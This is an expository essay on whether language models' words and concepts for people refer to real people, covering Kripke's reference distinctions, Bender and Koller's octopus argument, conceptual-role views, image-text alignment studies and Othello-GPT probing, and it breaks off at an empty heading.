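# Whether language models' concepts of people refer to real people or only to patterns of words

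## What it means for a model's word or concept to refer to people

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, so most of what it learns about people comes from what people have written. Its output contains many words for people, including names, pronouns and the noun "human". When a person uses one of these words, it normally refers to somebody. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this is also true when a model produces the word. They also disagree about whether the internal states a model uses to handle text about people are about people or only about how writers use certain words.

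Whether a model's concept of a human refers to people matters in practice, because a model may learn from text to speak and act as if it cares about humans. If the concept covers only how the word "human" is used, that care may not be about anyone.

### How a model turns text into numbers

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors for the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (over a hundred billion numbers in a large model) to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). For instance, if "mathematician"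 follows "Peano was an Italian" in the text, the adjustment makes that continuation slightly more likely.

Developers repeat this over hundreds of billions of words in a stage they call pre-training. No one shows the model what a word stands for during this stage. Words that appear in similar contexts get nearby vectors, so "human" should end up close to "person" and far from "granite". Linguists in the 1950s proposed that a word's meaning can be inferred from the contexts it appears in, an idea they called the distributional hypothesis.

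After pre-training, a language model can continue text plausibly but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers next train it on instructions paired with good answers. In preference tuning, which follows, human judges compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict the judges' choices, then trains the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly, while limiting how far it departs from its earlier behaviour. Another, direct preference optimization, adjusts the probabilities of the two responses directly, without the scoring model.

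In pre-training, the right answer is always another piece of text, but in preference tuning a judge can mark a response down for being false, and whether it is false depends on facts outside the text.

### Form, reference and concept

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. A model that learns only from text receives only form. Reference is the relation between a word or other representation and the thing in the world it stands for, its referent. "Barack Obama", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), refers to a particular man. Reference is narrower than meaning, which Bender and Koller define as the relation between a form and the communicative intent behind it, or what somebody wants to get across. A model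 could fail to learn meaning in this sense and still produce words that refer.

Philosophers often say that words "hook onto" things. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, finds this image too simple because it suggests a single line from one isolated word to one isolated object. Nobody can inspect such a line in another person's head, so people judge that a speaker is talking about Paris from how the speaker answers questions, draws distinctions and accepts corrections. This is a fair account of how we find out that someone is referring to something, but it is disputed whether those abilities also make the word refer or are only signs that it does.

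The philosopher Saul Kripke drew a further distinction, between word reference (he called it semantic reference) and speaker reference. He began from the difference between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. In his example, repeated in the course notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, one burglar tells another that the cops are around the corner. The words give the location of the police, but the burglar means that it is time to leave. Kripke applied the same difference to reference. Two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." In their language "Jones" names Jones, not Smith, yet in some sense both of them have just talked about Smith. Jones is therefore the word's referent, and Smith is the speakers' referent.

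Kripke defined the speaker's referent as the thing the speaker wishes to talk about and believes the word stands for. Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, doubts that speaker's reference is a kind of reference at all. Someone who means to email one person but emails another by mistake has not emailed the first in some special sense of "email". That may be right about the word "refer", but the distinction between speaker's reference and semantic reference is still useful for language models, because speaker's reference on Kripke's definition requires a wish and a belief, and it is controversial whether a model has either. Kripke's test is to ask speakers whom they had in mind and go by the true answer, but this does not settle the matter for a chatbot, which will reply fluently whether or not it had anyone in mind.

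For this reason, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask only whether a model's words refer, for example whether "Peano" in its output refers to Peano. They leave open whether the model itself refers to him.

A model's concept of people, as the term is used here, is an internal state that plays a stable part in how the model handles the subject of people. The state need not resemble a human thought. A word can refer to someone even if the system that produces it has no concept of that person. When a photocopier reproduces the name "Peano", the name on the copy still refers to the mathematician, although no state of the photocopier stands for him. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a language model is a harder case, since most of its sentences are new and have no human author. They argue that if the model's internal states refer, its words can get their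 meaning from those states.

Even if a model's internal state matched facts about people, that would not be enough to show that the state refers to them. One reason for caution, given in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is that models with different architectures can arrange their internal states in similar geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

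### What reference leaves open

A speaker can refer to a person while being wrong about them. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with Luke, a man taking a logic class. All he has ever read about Peano is one sentence, which mistakenly says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The text is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is a false statement about Peano, so "Peano" in Luke's message must refer to Peano. If ants crossing the sand at a picnic happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, the trail would not be a false statement about anybody, and a trail in the shape of "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would not be a true one.

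When a chatbot invents a court case or a marriage for a real person, the error does not show that the name fails to refer to them. The person would naturally complain that the model had spread a falsehood about them, and that complaint presupposes that the name does refer to them. A record of correct answers does not prove reference either, for the same reason that the ants' correct sentence would not.

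Whether a model's concepts refer to anything is also a separate question from whether the model understands or is conscious. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges in a scene, and many philosophers and scientists say that these cells represent edges, though no one thinks the cells understand what an edge is. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general point in a 2026 blog post that shares the title of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They write that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. One can therefore hold that a model's concept of a human is about humans and that the model is not conscious. One could also hold that a system is conscious but that its words refer to nothing outside it, though few people defend this view.

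### What "human" might stand for

Suppose that a model has a concept that goes with the word "human". There are at least three candidates for what it stands for.

A model's word or concept for people could refer to any of three things. The most natural candidate is people themselves, the living human beings whom a person ordinarily means by the word. The second is the word's patterns of use: which words appear near it, what tends to follow it, and which sentences containing it writers accept. A concept of that kind has textual content, which is content about words rather than the people they describe. The third is the characters in texts. Novels, films and news stories portray many humans, some real and some invented, and a model might have learned about these figures as the texts portray them. Some philosophers make a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's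 *Fictional Entities* (2018), they hold that even the Napoleon of *War and Peace* is a special fictional entity, distinct from the emperor.

Whether a model has made a mistake can depend on what its concept of people refers to. Many writers have repeated the sentence "Humans use only ten per cent of their brains". It is false of living people, but it is true of the heroes of some science fiction, and it fits a common pattern of continuing the phrase "humans use only" very well. A model that produces the sentence is therefore mistaken if its concept of humans refers to living people, but not if it refers to those heroes or to patterns of words.

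A concept built out of word patterns need not be about word patterns. A map of Paris consists of ink on paper, but it is about Paris. So the fact that all of a model's information about humans comes from text does not by itself support the view that its concept of people refers only to patterns of words. But anyone who thinks the concept refers to living people has to explain how a concept learned from text comes to refer to them.

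The answer might also be none of the three. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's concepts do not correspond to human ones at all. A model could track a feature that helps it predict or earn reward, and that feature might only partly overlap with being human.

### Four test words

General arguments about reference are hard to judge without examples, and an argument that works for one kind of word may fail for another. Four words are good test cases for these arguments.

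"Peano" names a real person, the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who died in 1932. Proper names are the standard example of words that refer, so if a model's words refer at all, this one should. The example isolates the question of whether learning from text can let a model refer to a particular person it has never encountered and may be badly misinformed about. But many names have several bearers, and anyone may call a hedgehog "Napoleon", so an account of how names refer must also explain which bearer a given use picks out.

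Sherlock Holmes never lived, though his name looks like a real man's and the stories give him an address, a profession and a friend. Philosophers disagree about whether the name refers to anything. Some hold that it refers to nothing. Others, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls creationists, think Holmes is an abstract object that Arthur Conan Doyle created by writing the stories. On both views, "Holmes" does not refer to someone who lived, whereas "Peano" does. An account of reference in language models is wrong if it makes "Holmes" refer to a living detective. It has to explain the difference between the two names, and it isn't obvious that the form of the sentences about the two men is enough to do that.

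"Human" is a general term that applies to billions of people nobody has written about, and to those who will be born tomorrow. Even if a model's "Peano" refers to Peano, its "human" might still refer only to the people who appear in its training text. The closest examples in the literature are words for natural kinds. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss speakers who cannot tell an elm from a beech, but whose word "beech" still refers to beeches, including those they have never seen. For concern about people in general, the most important question is whether a model's "human" works the same way.

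The word "you", said to a present user, has no fixed referent to inherit, because it is an indexical, a word whose referent changes with the situation in which someone uses it. Philosophers disagree about whether a simple rule, such as "the person addressed", is enough to determine the referent or whether the speaker's intentions also matter. Small changes in a text can change who "you" refers to. In one item from *Un-considering Contextual Information* (2025), a test of how models handle indexicals, a narrator calls the reader Ryan and then reports what somebody told a man named Samuel. "You" refers to Ryan if the narrator writes that "he said that Gregory saw you", but to Samuel if the narrator puts the remark "Gregory saw you" in quotation marks. "You" can also refer to nobody in particular, as in "you never know".

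A chatbot's user may appear nowhere in its training text, so a theory that traces "Peano" back through older texts can't trace a reference to her in the same way. But she is in contact with the model in a way that Peano never was, because what she types causes the model's present state.

Researchers give five competing answers about these cases. Bender and Koller argue that text alone cannot connect a model's words to people, because nothing in the form of a word reveals what lies outside language. Piantadosi and Hill, among others, hold that the relations among words carry enough structure to give a concept meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may inherit their reference from the people who wrote the text, who were already using those words to refer to other people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reply in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words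 refer only when a speaker has the right intentions, and that models have no such intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world, including people, and that this connects the model to them.

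## The case that text alone cannot reach people: the octopus argument

Bender and Koller give the most pessimistic of the five answers. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. If they are right, a model trained on millions of sentences about people has learned the patterns in those sentences but nothing about the people they refer to.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she had grown tired of arguing on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand. She said that Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, suggested they settle the matter with a peer-reviewed paper. The argument continued after the paper was published, and the paper's story about an octopus became the standard example on both sides.

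### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) joins an expression e to an intent i that a speaker can use e to convey, and understanding an expression means recovering i from e. An intent always concerns something outside language, which may be a person, a bank account or an imaginary world. For example, someone who asks when Malala Yousafzai was born wants to know something about a woman, not about her name.

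One expression can serve many intents, so Bender and Koller add a middle layer, the standing meaning, which is what an expression conventionally means in any context. A listener starts from the standing meaning and uses the situation to guess the intent. Bender (2026) illustrates the difference between standing meaning and intent in a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*. A woman wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. Her friend says yes. She concludes that he thinks she should take the umbrella, and he replies that he never said so. They can disagree about what he meant even though everyone agrees on what "yes" means in English.

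### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A sends. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

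At first this goes well, because much of what the castaways send is small talk and the octopus has overheard plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how B's own catapult turned out. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" stands for, so it cannot build anything. It might still pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because A will assume the reply comes from someone who followed her instructions. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say that the octopus has no idea what she means and can offer nothing useful, so A would discover the deception if she survived.

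Bender and Koller make the same point without an octopus. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. The model is then asked to run a program and give the result. They agree that this would be a ridiculous request, and they think the reason is instructive: the training data leave out what the code does. In a companion example, a model learns from English text and, separately, from unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a new picture are jumping.

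Both stories have well-known precedents. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle held that nothing in it does. Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Searle granted that his room would answer well, but Bender and Koller did not grant this to the octopus, so they risked being contradicted by a system that learned only from text and answered well.

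### The argument step by step

Without the sea and the islands, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The meaning of an expression is its link to an intent, and through the intent to something outside language.
2. A model trained only on text receives expressions, and never the intents or the things they concern.
3. Expressions alone carry no information about which intents or things go with them.
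4. Nothing can learn a relation from data that carry no information about one side of it.

It follows that the model cannot learn meaning. Concluding that its words refer to nobody requires another premise, that a word refers only if the system producing it has learned what the word means. Bender and Koller do not argue for this premise. As *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out, they asked whether models understand language, not whether a model's internal states represent anything. That paper also gives a version of the argument about internal states, in which a model confined to text cannot represent things outside language because it lacks the right causal or informational relations to them.

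Disputing the argument's definition of meaning does not help much here. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which criticises researchers for exaggerating the failures of language models, accepts the proof under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not under others. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) takes up one of those others. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference from its sense, roughly the way the word presents its referent, and the paper argues that a model's representations could carry something like sense. Perhaps they could, but whether "human" refers to real people is a question about reference, which is a link to something outside language on any definition.

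The claim that the model receives only expressions fits pre-training on text, but not most of the chatbots that people now use. Bender and Koller say that their argument does not cover systems whose data go beyond form. Their examples of data that might supply grounding include photographs paired with text, and dialogues annotated for whether the communication succeeded. Those annotated dialogues seem a lot like the data used in preference tuning, in which people judge a model's replies. So by Bender and Koller's own account, the argument does not fully cover many present systems. It also does not address the harder question of how far a rater's judgement connects a model to people, and not just to the rater's approval.

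Most of the dispute is about whether expressions alone carry no information about the world. The Java example is meant to make this obvious, but Bender and Koller acknowledge a problem with it. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare the result with the expected output, so the input-output pairs that were supposed to be missing are in the text. They reply that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret these tests. It is hard to see why, since a model that has to predict the next token of a unit test will do better if it gets the expected output right. Ordinary training therefore already pushes the model towards learning what the code does.

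Ordinary prose has many passages of this kind, such as recipes that describe how the dish came out, or questions followed by true answers. In the teaching materials *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) compares the octopus to early astronomers. They could not visit or move the stars, and at first they did not know why the lights in the sky moved as they did, but they arrived at a good theory by preferring simple explanations to complicated ones. The octopus might do the same with the messages. In Guerzhoy's most convincing example, the octopus notices that certain words turn up when the tide changes. But this gives the octopus some access to the castaways' world, and in his questions for students, Guerzhoy treats that as a kind of cheating and asks them to imagine the case without it.

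*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) goes further and objects that arguments like this one "inevitably collapse into dualism", the view that mind is something apart from the physical world. That seems unfair to Bender and Koller, because the photographs and conversation partners they ask for are part of the physical world. The paper's stronger argument is that learning from language is learning about the world, because people use language to store what they know.

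So the premise is too strong as it stands, because text carries a great deal of information about the world outside it. It is unclear whether that information is enough to settle which things, and which people, the words are about. Defenders of structure think it may be, and some papers, including *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), point to similarities between what models learn from text and what other models learn from images.

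### Recognising, replying and referring

The octopus story contains three claims that are easy to confuse: that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from among other objects, that its replies will eventually expose it as an impostor, and that its words refer to nothing. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

The claim about picking out coconuts is plausible for a learner that has had only text, though *The Singleton Fallacy* questions whether a being raised on language alone would learn anything new from later gaining a body. But a word can refer to a thing its user cannot recognise, as the case of elms and beeches showed. Very few people who mention Peano could find him in a group photograph. Models trained on captioned images can now pick out a coconut in a picture, which is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument because captions are the kind of extra data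 they asked for.

The claim about replies was a prediction, and it has failed. Bender and Koller tested it in December 2019 on GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a passage in which a man chased by a bear, holding only sticks, asks a survivalist what to do, and they printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells him to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, he tells him to put the sticks over his head, after which his heart will stop and he will feel no fear. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM".

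OpenAI had already released GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, by the time the paper appeared in July 2020. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he repeatedly tried to expose GPT-3 as a party trick with logic questions, but had to admit to his group that it was much more than that. Current chatbots easily generate advice for the bear attack, typically not to run, to look large, to back away and to use the sticks only as a last resort. They can also generate working Java code and long discussions of how to design a coconut catapult.

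Most of these chatbots learned from more than raw text, so their success does not directly refute a claim about pure language models. Arithmetic is a clearer test. Guerzhoy cites work in which small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learned to add integers, and he considers this a plain counterexample to Bender and Koller's prediction.

They expected the octopus to fail because people always have new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding. A network that has learned to add has picked up a procedure that works on sums it never saw, without memorising every sum. A procedure for giving advice about sticks and bears may be similar, though much messier.

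None of this disproves the claim that the octopus's words refer to nothing. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* observed in 2021 that the argument from form does not by itself predict how well models will do on tasks that take place entirely in language. Bender and Koller made a similar point about machine translation. Some systems were learning to translate using separate texts in the two languages, with no paired sentences. If these became as accurate as ordinary systems, they wrote, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but one could also infer that accurate translation does not require understanding.

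One could give the same reply about the bear and say that good advice would not show that the octopus grasps what A means. But then bad advice was never good evidence that it doesn't, and the bear scene, which did much to persuade readers, no longer supports the conclusion. That leaves only the four-step argument, whose third premise is doubtful.

Good replies do not establish reference either. They show that a model has learned a great deal about how bears, sticks and frightened people behave, or at least about how writers describe their behavior. A defender of Bender and Koller can say that A connects the advice to the actual bear when she reads it. Bender argued similarly in a March 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that a chatbot makes sense only because the people talking to it are making sense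 of it. Readers do interpret a chatbot's text, but they also interpret letters from friends, and the words in those letters refer to real things. A reader's interpretation therefore cannot show that a text had no referents before she read it.

Bender's conclusion has not changed since 2020. In her slides from a 2024 talk, Bender (2024), she again defines meaning as a relation between form and something external to language. She grants that patterns of use give clues to similarity of meaning but "nothing like understanding". She told TIME that a machine-learning system cannot be expected to learn what is not in its training data. The summary of the octopus paper in the February 2026 lecture is that a learner given only form learns only patterns in form, with no mention of the failure that the bear was supposed to cause. This version is easier to defend because no benchmark result can refute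 it.

Bender was less careful in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a model is more reliable on some subjects than on others, while a Magic 8 Ball is no more likely to be right about arithmetic than about anything else. She may have meant that a model does not aim at the truth even when its output is correct. That is a serious claim, but it is about purposes, and testing it would require looking at how developers train the model.

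### What people could be for the octopus

The only things outside the water that the octopus deals with are two people, although the story focuses on coconuts and bears. This matters, but Bender and Koller say little about it.

The castaways might discuss people who are not on either island, such as Peano one evening and Sherlock Holmes the next. The octopus picks up two names, each with a profession and a list of achievements. On Bender and Koller's argument, neither name is connected to anyone, so for the octopus there is no difference between a man who lived and a man who never did. This is a problem for the argument, because it implies that if the octopus sent a false message about Peano, it would not be saying anything false about him. Bender and Koller could reply that the message is false only as A interprets it.

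Another possible explanation is that the names have a history of use that the octopus has joined without knowing it. In a 2026 lecture, Bender quotes the philosopher Paul Ricœur, who held that writing stretches and complicates the tie between a speaker and what was said but does not abolish it. She is describing how human readers imagine a mind behind a text, but those who think a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text rely on a similar tie.

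The octopus might learn more about what "human" refers to than about what "coconut" refers to, because humans send the messages it detects. It can tell which end of the cable each message came from, so it could notice that the signals from one end follow their own pattern, such as stopping at night, and that "I" goes with different complaints depending on which end it comes from. If the castaways call themselves human often enough, the octopus might form a rough idea of humans as the kind of thing that sends these signals. That concept would include no faces or bodies, and it might wrongly exclude everyone who never uses a telegraph, but it would be about the senders and not only about the word. This is harder for a model in pre-training, because its text comes as recorded fragments from countless writers, often with nothing to show where one person stops and another starts.

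The story even requires the octopus to have some such idea, because the octopus, being lonely, pretends to be B. It couldn't do that without having B in mind in some way, if only as whoever used to answer at the other end. So Bender and Koller give the octopus thoughts about a particular person before they conclude that it has learned no meaning. This isn't a contradiction, since a creature can think about someone without knowing what any English word means, but it does show that lacking English is different from being cut off from people. It also limits what we can learn from the story about language models, because the story assumes that the octopus can have someone in mind, and whether a model can is exactly what is in dispute.

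Once the octopus has cut the cable and is replying to A in B's place, it can test its guesses about what she means. It couldn't do this while it was only eavesdropping, and Bender and Koller think it hopeless to reconstruct intents from forms without some way of guessing at them and testing the guesses. Now the octopus can ask A what a coconut is for, use the word in its next message and see whether she objects, so that she corrects its use of words as she might correct a child's.

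Bender and Koller would say that a child gets much more than this, and they cite evidence from studies of language learning. Dutch children who chose to watch German television reportedly did not learn German from it. Infants learning English came to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new label from an adult who was attending to the same object with them, but not from a voice behind a screen. The Mandarin result concerns sounds, not meanings, and all of these findings describe how young children learn, not what any possible learner could do. But they do suggest that language learning depends on a shared object of attention, which the octopus and A lack because they share only the messages themselves.

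A chatbot and its user are in much the same position, unless the user uploads a picture. Each influences the other, since the model's output affects what the user types next. If that is enough for reference, then "you" in the model's reply refers to whoever is typing, much as it would in a letter to a stranger. "You" would still refer to whatever was typing if that were another program, so this kind of contact could tie "you" to a particular user without making the model's concept of a human apply to her.

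## The case that patterns in text mirror the human world closely enough

The octopus could learn only from the relations among messages. Some researchers think such relations are enough, or nearly enough, for a concept of people. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its role among other concepts, so a model could have much of the concept "human" even if that concept referred to nobody. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, sorts the positions in this debate in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) by distinguishing inferential semantics, which concerns how words bear on one another, from referential semantics, which concerns what they stand for. Piantadosi and Hill credit models with inferential semantics. Søgaard goes further and argues that a model can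 probably learn referential semantics from raw text too.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

To explore what makes something a postage stamp, Piantadosi and Hill imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, and stamps that intelligent ants make out of pheromones. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the referents can't determine the concept. The cases share a role: someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so the letter gets delivered. When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with one.

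"Human" has a role of this kind. Humans have parents, grow old, feel pain, make promises and sue one another, and each of those words has its own role. A model that has learned these connections could apply "human" to a child born tomorrow as easily as we apply "stamp" to the glass stamp. The view also explains how "Sherlock Holmes" can be meaningful although no such detective lived. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of the king of San Francisco, who doesn't exist but would presumably live in the Presidio if he did.

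Proponents argue that text can reveal the roles that concepts play in people's thinking because those concepts produced the text. They compare this to gravity, which produced the movements of the moon and which a learner can work out from those movements. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data included no zinc ions. Many specialists found this sort of view plausible early on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

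Piantadosi and Hill concede a lot, though, on whom "human" refers to. They treat reference as a part of a concept's role that is relevant to some concepts and not to others, as colour is. "Peano" and "Holmes" both have rich roles, although only Peano existed. But they also say that the right relations among concepts let you determine the reference. If so, a concept's role is enough to determine its reference, which is the claim Søgaard tries to establish.

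### Laying one space over another

Søgaard imagines a radio that learns colour words from talk programmes and also has a one-pixel camera. The radio arranges the words by how similar their contexts are, so "violet" sits close to "purple", while "yellow" and "turquoise" sit further apart. The camera gives it a second arrangement, of the colours themselves. If the two arrangements have the same shape, the radio can work out which colour each word names by aligning them, without anyone showing it which word goes with which colour.

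The same procedure works for person words. The positions below are invented, and real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two.

| Word | Position of its photographs in an image model | Position of the word in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| man | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| woman | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| baby | (1, 5) | (−5, 1) |

Although the two models use different coordinates, "man" and "woman" are 3 apart in both, "woman" and "baby" are 4 apart, and "man" and "baby" are 5 apart. Suppose we already know that the photographs at (4, 1) go with "man" and those at (1, 5) go with "baby". A quarter turn, which sends any point (x, y) to (−y, x), moves both sets of photographs onto their words. The same turn moves the photographs of women from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), where the language model has "woman", so we can match them without knowing that pair in advance.

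Researchers put the image vectors in a matrix A and the matching word vectors in a matrix B. No rotation or reflection aligns real data perfectly, so they use Procrustes analysis to find the one, Ω, that minimizes the overall mismatch, ‖ΩA − B‖.

Blind matching is a harder version that starts with no known pairs and uses only the distances. Three words can be paired with three sets of photographs in six ways, and only one of them matches up the distances 3, 4 and 5. If men and women had been equally far from babies, two of the six pairings would have fitted equally well, and the procedure could not have distinguished men from women.

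### What the image studies found

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), Li, Kementchedjhieva, Søgaard and colleagues tested the version with known pairs on fourteen language models and fourteen image models, all now old. A language model gives "play" one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play", as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* explains, so the team averaged each word's vectors over Wikipedia sentences. They also averaged the vectors of each category's photographs. They fitted the rotation on 70 per cent of the pairs, applied it to the remaining photographs, and checked whether the right word was among the nearest of 79,059 candidates.

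With the best pair of models, the right word was among the nearest hundred 64 per cent of the time, among the nearest ten about a third of the time, and the nearest word about one time in twenty. Random guessing, matching by word length and frequency, and matching to shuffled words each put the right word among the nearest hundred less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger language models did better. The team argued that only the world could explain the resemblance, because the two kinds of model had learned from independent data.

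I̶t is hard to be so sure.

People chose what to photograph and how to categorise the photographs, and the best image model had trained on such categories, so shared human interests may explain part of the match. The word space also partly reflects spelling. Photographs of a royal palm, for example, landed near "palazzo", "palatinate" and "palming". Still, 64 per cent is far too high for coincidence, and it shows that a model can learn a good deal from text alone about which things look alike.

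The evidence about people is thinner. The candidates included person words such as "schoolmaster", but Li and colleagues broke down their main results by part of speech, frequency and number of meanings, with no separate score for people. With the best pair of models, words with a single meaning reached the right neighbourhood 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for words with four or more meanings. Words outside the 100,000 most common scored 64 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for those among the 10,000 most common. "Man", "woman" and "human" are the kind of words that mapped worst, since all three are very common and "man" can also mean a chess piece or the act of staffing a ship.

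The team could not get blind matching to work, but *It's a (Blind) Match!* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) reports success on small sets. Ten words and ten categories of photographs can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, few enough for a computer to find the best pairing with certainty. That pairing was right for up to 80 per cent of the categories in one collection of photographs and 100 per cent in another, against 10 per cent by chance. Those categories were all animals and vehicles. A larger collection includes men, women, boys, girls and babies, but the main results give one accuracy for each group of categories, and Schnaus and colleagues picked groups that already aligned well. Accuracy fell as the groups grew.

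Many researchers read such results as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, whatever data they learn from. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. Once they corrected for this, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared. Models still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the measures behind it differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

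*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even the agreement between image models and language models about neighbours. The original evidence came from only 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, the test takes the ten nearest pictures and the ten nearest captions and counts the overlap. The average overlap was 13.5 per cent on the original set, but it fell to 0.8 per cent when Koepke and colleagues drew the neighbours from 15 million items. Pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, kept much more of their agreement. In the larger set, an image model's nearest match for a car is a car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Longer captions raised agreement only up to about 250 words. The two kinds of model did agree about broad categories, but the thousand categories in that test include only three kinds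 of people: ballplayers, grooms and scuba divers.

If these results carry over to people, structure should help more in determining what "human" refers to than what "Peano" refers to. Image models and language models would probably both separate humans from dogs and granite. But a language model would put Peano near other logicians, and an image model would put his photograph near photographs of other bearded men.

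### Othello-GPT

Two spaces can resemble each other without the language model using the resemblance. The best-known evidence of such use comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games written as lists of moves such as "E3". The model never saw a board or the rules, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the team retrained it without any game that opens with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the model could not have been repeating games it had memorised.

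To look for the board inside the model, the team trained probes, small separate networks that use the model's activations to predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for probes on an untrained copy of the model. Simpler, linear probes did badly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that a follow-up study found linear probes work much better if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. So the model did represent the board in a simple form, but in terms of whose piece was on each square rather than its colour.

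A probe might pick up information that the model doesn't use. The team therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as the opposite colour, such as black instead of white on E6. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. The model evidently worked out its moves from something structured like a board.

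Yuan and Søgaard repeated the training with seven models and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding. But the alignment method they describe maps one Othello model's representation space onto another's. Both models learned from lists of moves, so their agreement shows that they learned the same structure, but not that either is connected to a board.

### Newman's problem

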